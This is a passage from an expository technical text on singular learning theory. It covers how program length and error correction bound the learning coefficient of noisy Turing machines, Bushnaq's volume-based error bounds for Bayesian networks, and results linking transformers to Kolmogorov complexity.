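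## Proofs about noisy Turing machines, where program length bounds the learning coefficient

Comparing the learning coefficient λ directly with program length requires a statistical model whose parameters are programs, but programs are discrete and λ describes volumes in a continuous space. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes the parameter space continuous by allowing the symbols of a program to be uncertain. It proves that, in the resulting model, a measure of the length of the shortest program bounds λ from above. Later work on the same model shows how λ can fall well below this bound.

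### Programs with uncertain symbols

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square of the tape at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each combination of current symbol and state, a rule in the machine's table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the head's movement (left, right or stay). A machine with N symbols and M states therefore has NM rules with three entries each. A universal machine can simulate any such machine by reading that machine's table from a description tape.

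Clift and colleagues replace every entry on the description tape with a probability distribution over the values that the entry could take. Such a table is a noisy code. The distribution for the written symbol has N − 1 free parameters, the one for the next state has M − 1, and the one for the movement has 2. Each rule thus has N + M parameters, and the space of noisy codes has dimension

d = NM(N + M).

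Ordinary programs are corners of this space, where every distribution puts all its probability on a single value.

To run a noisy code, the universal machine simulates a fixed number t of steps. At each step it scans the table for the rule that matches the current symbol and state, copies the rule's three entries and carries them out. Every time it uses an entry, it draws a new value from that entry's distribution, so two uses of the same entry can give different values. It also redraws quantities that depend on an entry, such as the current state, each time it compares them with a rule. Noise affects only the description tape, not the input or the universal machine's own workings.

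The probability of each final state is a polynomial in the parameters, because it is a sum over all the sequences of values the machine might draw, and the probability of each sequence is a product of parameters. The task is to reach a target state on each of a finite set of inputs, for example "accept" for strings with some property and "reject" for the rest. Any program that does so is a solution. Near a solution, the KL divergence between the target behaviour and a noisy code's behaviour is analytic, so Watanabe's volume law applies and the solution has a local learning coefficient.

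Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, simplify the calculation by mixing a small fixed probability μ of a random answer into both the target and the model. Near a solution, the KL divergence then stays within constant factors of

E(w) = Σ q(x) e(x, w)²,

where q(x) is the probability of input x and e(x, w) is the probability that the noisy code w gives the wrong answer on it. Constant factors don't affect λ, so one can compute λ from E alone. For the same reason, λ depends on which inputs can occur but not on how often each of them does.

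### The upper bound from program length

Clift and colleagues define the Kolmogorov complexity c(q) of a task q as the smallest value of M′N′ among the Turing machines that solve it, where M′ and N′ are the numbers of states and symbols that the machine uses. N′ must be at least the number of different symbols in the inputs. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with a uniform prior over noisy codes,

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c(q).

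Here M and N count all the states and symbols that the model allows, whether or not the program uses them.

The proof starts with a solution that has the smallest M′N′. The universal machine never applies the rules for symbols and states that this program doesn't use, so the entries of those rules can hold any distributions without changing the output. These entries therefore give flat directions in the space of noisy codes. Only the M′N′ rules in use remain, each with M + N parameters, and each parameter contributes at most 1/2 to λ, the amount it would contribute in a regular model.

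For example, a program with three symbols and two states has six rules. In a model that allows ten symbols and ten states, d is 2,000. The program leaves 94 of the model's 100 rules free, so 120 parameters remain and λ is at most 60. A regular model with the same d would have λ = 1,000.

The bound also depends on the size of the model. If the model allows 100 symbols and 100 states, the bound for the same program rises to 600, because there are more ways to misread each entry. This dependence is not only a product of the proof method, since no later step can correct a misreading of the state that the machine enters in its final step. There are M − 1 wrong values for this state, and each adds 1/2 to λ. With 100 states, λ is at least 49.5 for every task, however short the program. Ordinary program length doesn't count states that the model allows but the program doesn't use.

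The argument for the factor of ½ in the theorem fails for the deterministic target that Clift and colleagues use, which lacks the random answers Murfet and Troiani later added. If a noisy code gives the wrong answer with a small probability e, the KL divergence is −log(1 − e), which is about e instead of a multiple of e². A parameter that matters can therefore contribute 1 to λ instead of 1/2, so the argument can no longer halve the number of parameters. Every λ is twice what it would be under E, and the bound becomes (M + N) c(q). It is still proportional to program length, and the ranking of programs doesn't change.

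The smoothed model has a similar limitation when data are scarce. Its KL divergence is quadratic in e only when e is well below μ. If μ is too small for random answers to be detectable in the data, the posterior still behaves as if the divergence were linear in e, and λ log n under E understates the program's complexity penalty by about half.

The complexity c(q) is related to K but counts rules instead of bits. With three symbols and two states, a rule has 18 possible values and takes about 4.2 bits, so a table of six rules takes about 25 bits. Clift and colleagues argue that when the machine must print a given string and t is large enough, c(q) matches the usual Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant factor. The invariance theorem gives a much closer match between universal machines, up to an additive constant. A constant factor can reverse the ranking of two strings however long they are.

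Unlike K, c(q) is also computable once t and the inputs are fixed, because a search could run every table of a given size. With three symbols and two states, there are 18⁶ tables, or about 34 million. The proof therefore concerns programs of limited size and running time.

Clift and colleagues estimated λ for two tasks by sampling noisy codes from the posterior. In the task detectA, the machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The model has three symbols (A, B and a blank) and two states, so d = 30 and a regular model would have λ = 15. Theorem 4.1 does not improve on 15, because a machine that tells B from BA must be able to read the blank after the B, so every solution uses all three symbols and both states. The researchers get a better bound, λ ≤ (30 − 14)/2 = 8, from a family of solutions with 14 free dimensions. Their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending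 on string length and sampler settings.

In their other task, parityCheck, the machine must accept a string if it contains as many As as Bs. The model has 24 rules instead of 6, and 240 parameters. A regular model with that many parameters would have λ = 120, but the estimates were between 3.9 and 4.4. This is about the same as the estimate for detectA, although the table is four times as large. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran short chains and wanted only rough estimates, but it fits with λ being far below the bound from program length.

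### Learning the tape of a fixed machine

*Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics* (Waring, 2021), a master's thesis, puts the uncertainty on the tape of a fixed Turing machine instead of in a table of rules. This is more general because the fixed machine can be a universal one with a table of rules on its tape. The main technical result is that, for a natural class of tasks, a collection of polynomials called the fibre ideal strongly controls the learning process. An ideal contains some starting polynomials, all their multiples and all sums of these.

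Ideals are useful here because they leave out details of the program's behaviour that don't affect λ. For example, suppose the only parameter is r, the probability of misreading a certain symbol, and the probability of a wrong answer is 3r² − 2r³. This polynomial equals r²(3 − 2r), and near r = 0 the second factor is close to 3. The polynomial therefore generates the same ideal there as r², so λ is the same as if the probability of a wrong answer were r².

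Waring also orders tasks by how much they specify. A program is then the limit of a sequence of finite tasks, each more specific than the last, and the changing geometry of their ideals reflects the increasing complexity of the solution. Adding an input to a task adds a nonnegative term to E, so λ near a given program can rise but not fall as the task becomes more specific, while the program's length stays the same.

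Each of these constructions uses a machine that can simulate only machines within a fixed set of symbols and states, rather than a fully universal one. Clift and colleagues call the general case routine, and Murfet and Troiani see no theoretical obstacle to it. Waring leaves it out because it is unclear how a fully universal machine behaves under this kind of uncertainty.

### Error correction

Program length bounds λ only from above because a program can use a symbol and still depend on it very little. Suppose a program has a single uncertain bit, which the universal machine misreads with probability r, and a misreading always flips a yes-or-no output. The right output then has probability 1 − r instead of 1, and the wrong one has probability r instead of 0. The squared differences add up to 2r², which is twice E because it counts both outputs, but this constant factor doesn't affect λ.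 The error is quadratic in r, so the bit contributes 1/2 to λ.

If the program reads the bit three times and follows the majority, the output is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3r² − 2r³. The squared error is about 2 × (3r²)² = 18r⁴, so the bit contributes 1/4 to λ, like the parameter in the earlier example with error w⁴. The table continues the calculation to five readings. "Largest r" is the highest misreading probability that keeps the squared error below 10⁻⁶, and "bits" is −log₂ of that value, the number of bits needed to specify r precisely enough.

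| Readings | Misreadings tolerated | Probability of wrong output | λ | Largest r | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | r | 1/2 | 0.0007 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 1 | about 3r² | 1/4 | 0.015 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2 | about 10r³ | 1/6 | 0.042 | 4.6 |

The program that votes is longer because it needs instructions for repeating the reading and counting the votes, but its bit adds less to the learning coefficient. Voting helps only because the universal machine draws a new value at every reading. If it kept one value for the whole run, all three readings would agree and voting would have no effect.

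A program that tolerates s misreadings of a bit gives a wrong output with probability of order r^(s+1) or smaller. The squared error then has order at least 2(s+1), so λ ≤ 1/(2(s+1)). A cruder argument, which shows only that the order is greater than s+1, gives λ ≤ 1/(s+2). The two bounds agree when s = 0, but for s = 1 they are 1/4 and 1/3, and the majority vote attains 1/4.

Murfet and Troiani prove the sharper bound in a form that covers several parameters. Their Corollary 7.2 applies to a restricted model, which allows a chosen set J of possible errors and treats everything else as free of noise. If there are d_J allowed errors, and the program still gives the right answer on every input when any C or fewer of them occur, then

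λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)),

where λ_J is the local learning coefficient in the restricted model. For a single allowed error this is the bound 1/(2(s+1)), with C = s. More readings can make C as large as one likes, so in the restricted model a long program can have a λ_J close to zero.

The corollary does not cover the full space of noisy codes, where a misreading of the final state is always fatal and the instructions that count the votes are also open to error. Voting can then either lower or raise λ. Suppose a program has 100 bits, each of which flips the output if the machine misreads it. These bits contribute 50 to λ. Running the program three times and taking a majority vote reduces their contribution to 25. If the voting requires 20 unprotected bits, these add 10, and the longer program has the lower learning coefficient, at 35. The shorter program has the lower coefficient if the voting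 requires more than 50 unprotected bits.

### The geometry of one small program

Murfet and Troiani calculate the curvature of E in every direction around one program for detectA. The program starts in the reject state and moves right while it reads Bs. When it reads an A, it switches to the accept state and stays where it is. They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely, and count the single misreadings that would change the answer.

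Each of the 30 parameters is the probability of one particular misreading. For 24 of them, a single misreading never changes the answer on any of the six inputs. The other six are the probabilities of

- entering reject instead of accept after reading A in the accept state (a),
- entering reject instead of accept after reading A in the reject state (b),
- entering accept instead of reject after reading B in the reject state (c),
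- entering accept instead of reject after reading a blank in the reject state (g),
- staying instead of moving right after reading B in the reject state (s), and
- moving left instead of right after reading B in the reject state (l).

To second order, their counts give

E = (1/6) [3a² + (c + g)² + (b + c + 2s + l)² + 4c²].

Each term in the square brackets is the squared probability of a wrong answer on one input. For example, (b + c + 2s + l)² is the term for BA, and s has a coefficient of 2 because that misreading would change the answer at either of two separate draws. Since E is a sum of four independent squares, it curves in only 4 of the 30 directions.

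In the formula, the probability b matters only for BA, because of how the program reads its input. On A, AB and AA, the program stays over the A and reads it again in the second step, so it can correct a mistake from the first step without any voting. On BA, it doesn't reach the A until the last step, so it can't read it again.

This calculation is an instance of a general formula. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of single misreadings of type i that would make the answer on input x wrong. Half the second derivative of E in directions i and j is the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. E therefore curves in every direction only if no gᵢ is a linear combination of the others. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate sets of rules, the second derivatives between the two sets are zero, so the geometry of E reflects a separation that program length does not measure.

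λ is larger than the value of about 2 that four curved directions might suggest, because two of the 26 flat directions lead out of the space of noisy codes, as Murfet and Troiani note. These two are trade-offs, such as raising s by 0.01 while lowering b by 0.02. At the program itself, b and s are both zero, and a probability can't be negative, so neither can be lowered. Keeping E below ε therefore requires all six probabilities to be at most some multiple of ε^(1/2), and together they contribute 3 to λ.

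The other 24 parameters contribute at most 1/4 each, or 6 in total, because at least two of those misreadings must occur together to change the answer. These parameters can still affect the result. On input A, for instance, the machine could write a B over the A and then misread the rule for reading B in the accept state, which would lead it to reject. The local learning coefficient of this program therefore lies between 3 and 9, below the upper bound of 15 from Theorem 4.1.

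### Two programs for the same function

Two programs that compute the same function give the same probabilities to any data, but the posterior can still favour one because of its neighbourhood in parameter space. By the free energy formula, the posterior probability of a small region around a solution is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), where n is the number of data points and λ is the local learning coefficient. If the coefficients of two solutions differ by 1/4, the region around the one with the lower coefficient is about 32 times as probable after a million data points. Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm to another even when both are perfectly accurate, a view they call structural Bayesianism.

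If two programs have different coefficients, it follows that their posterior probabilities differ for large n. The evidence that actual programs for the same function differ in λ is weaker. Murfet and Troiani compare the detectA program above with one found in an earlier sampling experiment, which overwrites symbols and moves left after finding an A. However, they compare them only in the direction b, where both have a coefficient of 1/2. The error-correction bound gives a reason to expect differences elsewhere, but it applies to the restricted model. Murfet and Troiani also expect that some lower-order terms in the free energy may matter a good deal for programs, so λ alone may not determine which program has the higher posterior probability at realistic sample sizes.

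With limited data, a program that fails on a few inputs can outweigh every solution if its λ is low enough. Clift and colleagues suggest that regions around such programs are one reason gradient descent often gets stuck when it is used to learn programs.

### Dependence on the encoding of programs

All of these coefficients depend on how the universal machine stores and reads programs. Murfet and Troiani state in their definitions that the geometry depends on the universal machine, on how noise enters the computation and on the time limit t, but the value of μ does not affect λ. Clift and colleagues suggest that a designer could make use of the dependence on the machine by adding special states that each run a whole subroutine, which would amount to a higher-level programming language. This would change λ and might make programs easier to learn.

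However, λ's dependence on the universal machine is a problem for comparing it with Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but the change in λ has no such bound in general. For example, a universal machine whose description tape uses only two symbols can be modified to read each symbol three times whenever it needs it and follow the majority. The machine's own workings are free of noise, so it always identifies the majority correctly. The old and new machines behave identically on ordinary programs, so every string has exactly the same Kolmogorov complexity on both. But the new machine turns each misreading probability r into about 3r², which halves λ near every program. The gap between the two values of λ grows in proportion to λ, so no additive constant can bound it.

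Halving every coefficient preserves the order of the programs, but a machine that votes on only some symbols can reverse it. Suppose one program depends on ten symbols that control the head's movements and two that control its states, while another depends on five of each, and any misreading of these symbols flips the output. Their coefficients are 6 and 5. If the universal machine votes only on the movement symbols, the coefficients become 3.5 and 3.75, so the first program now has the lower one, although neither program's length has changed.

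The learning coefficient of a program therefore depends on both the program and a model of how its parts can vary. In ordinary statistical models, it similarly depends on the choice of parameters. A neural network's architecture fixes this choice, so defining λ doesn't require picking a universal machine. Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply directly to networks, though. A similar bound would require a way for the network's weights to encode a program and for its layers to simulate the machine that runs it.

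## Error bounds for networks treated as collections of programs

The Solomonoff prior favours short programs by design. The usual prior over a network's weights, which is uniform or Gaussian, can also favour short programs, even though it seems unrelated to them. Bushnaq uses an argument about unused bits to explain how this can happen, then derives an upper bound on the prediction errors of a Bayesian neural network. In this bound, a volume in weight space replaces program length. The volume resembles the one that defines the learning coefficient λ, but the two can differ widely.

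### The padding argument

Suppose a universal machine runs strings of exactly 20 bits, and each of the 2²⁰ possible strings has the same prior probability. Suppose one of its programs is 8 bits long and self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell where the program ends and never reads the bits after it. The other 12 bits can take any values, so 2¹² strings run this program, and their share of the prior is 2¹²/2²⁰ = 2⁻⁸. A self-delimiting 12-bit program leaves only 8 bits free, so 2⁸ strings run it and its share is 2⁻¹².

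Of the 2^T strings of length T, 2^(T−ℓ) begin with a given program of length ℓ. Their share is 2^(−ℓ), whatever T is, as long as the program fits. This is also the probability that a machine fed random bits would read that program, as in Solomonoff's definition of his prior. A function that several programs compute gets the sum of their shares, which is at least 2^(−K).

If every string computed a different function, the uniform prior would give each function the same probability, 2⁻²⁰. The preference for short programs comes entirely from degeneracy, in which many strings run the same program. In a network, weights that can vary without changing the outputs act as padding, and the volume of weights replaces the number of strings. The unused rules in Clift and colleagues' noisy Turing machines lower λ for the same reason.

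### Total error when averaging over programs

In Bushnaq's setting, a predictor receives a sequence of inputs, each a string of bits. After each input, it assigns probabilities to the two possible labels, 0 and 1, and then receives the correct label. A probabilistic program μ generates the labels from the inputs. The predictor averages the predictions of all programs of length T, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the labels so far. Its error on a label is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that label.

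If μ fits within T bits, the total expected error over n labels is at most

K(μ) + Σ H(μ(·|xᵢ)),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on the machine in use. H(μ(·|xᵢ)) is the entropy of the label for input xᵢ, which is the average error of someone who already knows μ.

The proof multiplies the probabilities the predictor gave to all n labels. By Bayes' rule, this product equals the average, over the prior, of the probabilities the individual programs give to the whole sequence. Strings that begin with the shortest program for μ make up at least 2^(−K(μ)) of the prior. The average is therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability μ gives to the sequence, and taking negative logarithms turns this factor into K(μ) extra bits.

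When μ is deterministic, the entropies are zero and the total error is at most K(μ). Each time the predictor gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, the total error grows by at least one bit. With an 8-bit rule, this can happen at most eight times, however long the sequence is.

The proof makes no assumption about how the inputs are generated. Watanabe's theorems require independent data from a fixed distribution, but here the kind of input can change halfway through the sequence, as long as μ still generates the labels.

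No computer can carry out this procedure in full, because some programs never halt. Bushnaq therefore also considers a machine with a limited number of steps and a limited amount of memory. The true process μ may be too expensive for this machine, so the bound uses any program μ* that stays within the limits:

K(μ*) + Σ [H(μ(·|xᵢ)) + D(μ(·|xᵢ)‖μ*(·|xᵢ))].

The bound includes the length of μ* once and adds its inaccuracy for every label. After a million labels, a 1,000-bit program that loses 0.01 bits per label gives a bound of 11,000 bits above the entropy, and a 5,000-bit program that loses 0.001 bits per label gives a bound of 6,000 bits. Both bounds hold, so the predictor's excess error is at most 6,000 bits.

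The choice of machine still matters only up to an additive constant, provided the new machine has enough time and memory to simulate the old one. A program that takes t steps on one machine takes on the order of t log t steps on another, and its memory use grows by a constant factor.

### A volume of weights in place of program length

For the network version, Bushnaq takes any family of functions f with D real-valued parameters and a uniform prior over a box with sides of length L. He picks a reference setting w* and a tolerance ε. The set W_ε contains every setting w for which log₂ f(y|x,w) is within ε of log₂ f(y|x,w*), for every possible input x and both labels y. He then defines

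C(w*, ε, f) = −log₂ (volume of W_ε / L^D).

This is the number of bits needed to pick out, from the whole box, the settings that behave almost exactly like w*. The total expected error of the Bayesian network over n labels is at most

C(w*, ε, f) + nε + Σ H(μ(·|xᵢ), f(·|xᵢ,w*)),

where the sum is the expected error of the fixed network w*. The proof is the same as before, with an integral over weights instead of a sum over programs. It keeps only the part of the integral that lies in W_ε, where each label's probability is at least 2^(−ε) times the probability under w*.

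C replaces K(μ*), and the term nε accounts for matching w* only approximately. Setting ε to zero would remove this term, but in most models W_ε would then have zero volume and C would be infinite. The bound holds for every w* and every ε. As in the two-part code, the best choice of ε shrinks as n grows. Bushnaq notes that the derivation also works for other priors, such as Gaussians.

The bound covers a learner that trains on pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors, but it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. If C is a million bits and the learner has used only a tenth of that by the end of training, the bound allows another 900,000 bits of excess error on the indoor pictures. It therefore implies only that the learner eventually recovers from the change. It also requires a reference network w* that does well indoors, because the sum includes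 the error of w* on the new inputs.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution volume

Singular learning theory uses V(ε), the share of parameter space whose average error on the training distribution is at most ε. C puts a condition on every input the network could receive, and it compares networks with w* rather than the truth. The tolerance can also be chosen freely in Bushnaq's bound, whereas singular learning theory sets it in proportion to 1/n.

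Bushnaq guesses that C tends to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), because a solution that generalises out of distribution also generalises in distribution, while the reverse is often false. But this reason implies that C tends to be larger. Fewer settings generalise out of distribution, so their volume is smaller and its negative logarithm is larger.

When w* reproduces the truth exactly, the proof is short. If every log-probability at w is within ε of its value at w*, the expected difference between them is also at most ε. This expected difference is the KL divergence from the truth, so the average error of w is at most ε. Every setting in W_ε therefore belongs to the set that V(ε) measures, and

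C(w*, ε, f) ≥ −log₂ V(ε).

The guess can be right when w* is imperfect. If w* has an average error of δ, the same argument shows only that C(w*, ε, f) ≥ −log₂ V(ε + δ). For example, if no network in the family has an error as low as ε, then V(ε) is zero and −log₂ V(ε) is infinite, but C can still be finite. C is smaller in that case because it measures closeness to an easier target. Bushnaq's bound accounts for the error of w* separately.

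A model with two weights shows how large the difference can be. It gives label 1 the probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the logistic function and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The true labels are fair coin tosses, so w* = (0, 0). In the training data, x₁ is always 1 or −1 and x₂ is 0, but in later inputs both may take any value between −1 and 1. The table gives the number of bits needed to pick out the acceptable weights at ε = 10⁻⁴.

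| Condition on the weights | Training inputs only | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most ε | 5.4 | 11.8 |
| Every log-probability within ε | 12.8 | 26.6 |

Here −log₂ V(ε) is 5.4 bits and C is 26.6 bits. Part of the gap comes from w₂, which affects the output only on inputs outside the training set. The rest comes from how each condition measures closeness. The KL divergence on the training inputs grows with the square of the weights, so its condition allows w₁ to be as large as 0.024. The log-probabilities change in proportion to the weights, so their condition limits w₁ to 0.00014. As ε shrinks, −log₂ V(ε) grows like ½ log₂(1/ε) and C grows like 2 log₂(1/ε).

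The extra bits in the bottom row are avoidable when w* reproduces the truth. Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives the same error bound for the set of weights whose KL divergence is at most ε at every input. This would replace 26.6 bits with 11.8. The remaining gap between 5.4 and 11.8 bits is needed to cover inputs missing from the training data.

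The set of possible inputs must also be bounded in this example. If x₁ and x₂ could be arbitrarily large, any nonzero weight would change some log-probability by more than ε, and C would be infinite. Bushnaq mentions that excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can lower C.

Bushnaq leaves open how C behaves in real networks and whether the sampling methods that estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) could also estimate C. Those methods measure how much the loss rises on the training data, so in the example they would detect w₁ and miss w₂. A network can therefore have a low estimated LLC and a high C.

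### The exchange between Murfet and Bushnaq

Bushnaq first presented these ideas in a sketch that he has since marked as superseded, warning that it contains many mistakes. He proposed there that Bayesian learning on a transformer or a recurrent network is a form of Solomonoff induction with limited resources, and that λ is therefore "sort of" a Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet disagreed that the second claim follows from the first.

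Murfet divides Solomonoff's error bound into two steps. First, for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior that gives the truth a positive probability, the excess error of a Bayesian mixture is at most the negative logarithm of the truth's prior probability. K appears only in the second step, with the choice of 2^(−K) for the prior probabilities.

With real-valued weights, however, the prior density affects only the constant term of the free energy, while the λ log n term grows with n. If λ = 100, λ log₂ n exceeds a constant of 1,000 bits after about a thousand data points. Murfet concludes that K is central to Solomonoff induction only because the set of programs is countable. Rounding the weights to floating-point numbers would make them countable, but the bound would then hold for any prior over them, so he sees no link to K unless someone builds K into the prior.

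Bushnaq replied that the architecture can build in a preference for short programs. A transformer that repeatedly feeds its output back into its input can simulate a universal machine, with some weights running the simulation and others storing a program. A shorter program leaves more of the storage weights free, so by the padding argument, a uniform prior over the weights favours short programs without anyone choosing a 2^(−K) prior.

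For weights of finite precision, he gave a bound in which K(μ) is multiplied by the number of bits per weight and another factor that grows with the network's width. He attributed the second factor to an inefficient construction and thought a better one could reduce it to 1, but he had no proof. The number of bits per weight matters for Murfet's objection because the term with K is not constant but grows with the precision.

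For real-valued weights, Bushnaq expected something like ½ log n to replace the number of bits per weight. The term with K would then correspond to the λ log n term in the free energy formula, so he and Murfet nearly agreed that λ is at most proportional to K. Murfet compared this bound to Theorem 4.1 of Clift and colleagues, which uses a different continuous version of programs. Bushnaq accepted that the phrase "sort of" a Kolmogorov complexity was misleading, since a transformer may have simpler ways to predict the data than simulating a universal machine.

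They were less sure how far λ could fall below the bound. Murfet pointed out that error correction can reduce the LLC below the number of bits a program uses. Bushnaq was trying to build error correction into his networks and didn't yet know whether it would work. Storing many bits in one parameter would also lower λ, and a single real number can in principle hold any number of bits, but Bushnaq had found it unexpectedly hard to store more than one bit per effective parameter.

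Even if λ were exactly proportional to K, the network's excess error would grow with n, while that of a Solomonoff predictor would not. If a 1,000-bit program is stored in 1,000 weights and each weight adds ½ to λ, the excess error after a million data points is about 10,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the Solomonoff predictor. But if the network's output depends only on the sign of each stored weight, half of each weight's range is acceptable. Each program bit then adds one bit to the excess error for every n, and nothing to λ. Such a network is not an analytic function of its weights, so Watanabe's theorems don't apply to it, but Bushnaq's bound does. Whether K appears in the constant term or in the coefficient of log n therefore depends on how the network's output depends on its weights.

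### Two conjectures

In his later post, Bushnaq replaces the claimed equivalence with two conjectures. Conjecture 1 is that a predictor based on programs does almost as well as one based on a network. For any setting w*, its total error would be at most

C(w*, ε, f) + K(f) + n(ε + ε̃) + Σ H(μ(·|xᵢ), f(·|xᵢ,w*)).

Here K(f) is the length of a description of the architecture, and ε̃ allows for rounding when the machine simulates the network. The machine must have enough time and memory for the simulation.

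Conjecture 2 is the reverse. For any program μ* that runs on the bounded universal machine M, the total error of the Bayesian network would be at most

K(μ*) + C(M, ε, f) + nε + Σ H(μ(·|xᵢ), μ*(·|xᵢ)),

where C(M, ε, f) is the number of bits it takes to describe M in the network's weights. If both conjectures hold, replacing programs with networks is almost like changing from one programming language to another.

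Conjecture 1 is the more plausible of the two. A program can begin with a description of the architecture and treat its remaining bits as the weights. Random bits then produce nearly uniform weights, so the programs that behave like w* have a prior share of about 2^(−K(f) − C).

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* comes close to proving Conjecture 1. Its theorem shows that the Solomonoff code length exceeds that of the Bayesian mixture by at most a constant for every data sequence, whether or not the samples are independent. Under the theorem's conditions, this bound and Bushnaq's volume argument together imply Conjecture 1 for a machine without resource limits, with a constant in place of the rounding term nε̃. But the theorem doesn't cover labels that depend on separate inputs. A rounding term also remains for a machine limited to T-bit programs, because it can't keep refining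 the weights indefinitely the way the paper's sampling program does.

Bushnaq expects Conjecture 2 to be false for architectures in general, because his definition of a network includes any parametrised family of functions, even polynomials. Suppose a model converts a cubic polynomial of one variable into a probability. A cubic changes sign at most three times, but a short program can make the labels alternate over ten intervals. The model will therefore keep getting some intervals wrong, and its excess error will grow in proportion to n. No finite value of C(M, ε, f) could offset this growth.

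Feedforward networks are a less extreme case. They pass each input through a fixed series of layers once, so they can imitate a program for only as many steps as they have layers. A program describes a loop once, but a feedforward network needs separate weights for each pass through the loop. Bushnaq's earlier sketch therefore suggested that λ in these networks is related to circuit size, meaning the number of elementary logic operations, rather than to program length. Circuit size can be much larger than program length. For example, determining whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s takes only a short loop in a program but at least 999,999 two-input gates in a circuit.

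Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, reports that Jacot (2025) proved a related theorem, which gives upper and lower bounds connecting circuit size to the smallest weight norm of a residual network. This is consistent with the suggestion, but a small norm and a large volume are different properties.

Recurrent networks can simulate a bounded universal machine, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back. Bushnaq originally thought this would be enough for Conjecture 2, but his attempts at a proof kept producing a factor greater than 1 in front of K(μ*). The difficulty comes from the padding. A Turing machine's head never reaches the unused bits, but unused weights in a network can still affect its calculations unless other weights suppress them. Those other weights must take particular values, which takes more bits to specify.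 Even a factor of 2 would change the prior greatly, reducing the guaranteed share of a 100-bit program from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰.

### Transformers as universal machines

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs transformers in which each bit of a program adds exactly one bit to the description length. The transformer's weights encode the rules of a universal machine, and extra tokens placed before the input serve as the program tape. Each of these tokens has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and one of those numbers stores a program bit as +1 or −1. Every layer has the same weights and performs one step of the machine, so longer runs require more layers but no additional weights. A longer tape requires only more embeddings.

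Their Theorem 1 states that there are two-part codes for these transformers that, as the limits on time and memory grow, approach the best possible compression up to an additive constant that doesn't depend on the data. The prior in the proof gives probability 2^(−|z|) to the weights that encode a program z of length |z|, and zero to all other weights. The proof therefore puts program length into the prior by hand, which is the case Murfet described, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary prior over weights favours short programs.

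Theorem 2 uses a more ordinary prior. The weights are independent, and those in the same group are drawn from the same mixture of Gaussian distributions. For the numbers that store the program, the mixture has two very narrow peaks, at +1 and −1, and choosing between them takes one bit for each bit of the program. The positions after the end of the program need no bits. They can keep their random values because the part of the network that reads the tape never reaches them. This is the padding argument applied to a transformer, without the interference that was a problem for Bushnaq. The prior isn't uniform, though, since the sender adjusts its peaks to suit the construction.

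Shaw and colleagues find that, with a uniform or single-Gaussian prior, each program bit takes more than one bit to encode. They illustrate this with a weight whose sign carries a single bit. The prior is a standard normal distribution, and the sender must describe the weight with another Gaussian. From their formula, getting the sign right 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits, and allowing only one error in a million takes 2.3 bits.

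The extra bits in this illustration come from requiring the sender to use a Gaussian. Half of a normal distribution, cut off at zero, would convey the sign without error using exactly one bit. A Bayesian learner isn't restricted to Gaussians and would arrive at this half-normal distribution automatically. So a uniform or Gaussian prior need not rule out a factor of 1 in Conjecture 2, provided the network depends only on the sign of a stored weight, not its size, and prevents unused weights from interfering.

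The bound on description length also depends on where the network stores the program. Shaw and colleagues consider storing it in the weights of the MLP layers, the feedforward part of a transformer, instead of in the embeddings. The number of MLP weights in their construction, and therefore the bound, then grows with the square of the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program would need on the order of a million bits. They don't prove that this quadratic growth is unavoidable, but they find that factoring the weight matrices, a standard compression method, would not help. If the layers don't share their weights, the bound also grows with the running time, which fits the argument that separate layers make circuit size the relevant measure.

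Musat proves a two-sided result, but for the norm of the weights. He considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, with weights restricted to multiples of a fixed number δ up to a maximum size. For each function, he takes the network with the smallest norm that computes it, where the norm is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values. Measured in units of δ^p, the smallest norm approaches

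K / log₂ K

as K grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1. For a function with a K of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000. Far fewer than a million nonzero weights are enough because their positions also carry information. Specifying a position takes about log₂ K bits.

This relation is much tighter than an upper bound on λ, but it concerns only the smallest network that computes a function. C and λ depend on how many other settings behave the same way. A function could have a small minimal network with very little volume around it.

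Musat also considers random weights, with mostly negative results. He draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights goes to infinity, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost all networks never produce any output. He considers it unlikely that common priors over weights, such as a Gaussian, match the universal prior over functions.

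These results don't refute Conjecture 2. A network with many nonzero weights can still compute a simple function if most of those weights are padding. Musat leaves open whether such priors favour simple functions. The conjecture also concerns a network of fixed size, and it remains unproved for architectures that can simulate a universal machine.

Even a proof of Conjecture 2 might not explain why neural networks generalise well. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses scepticism about attempts to understand neural networks' bias towards simple functions through Solomonoff's theory. In a Bayesian analysis, a learner's prior contains its assumptions, and on this view nothing strictly justifies the prior. The practical task is then to find out what assumptions a network's prior contains, whether or not that prior resembles Solomonoff's.

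### Learners that only approximate the ideal

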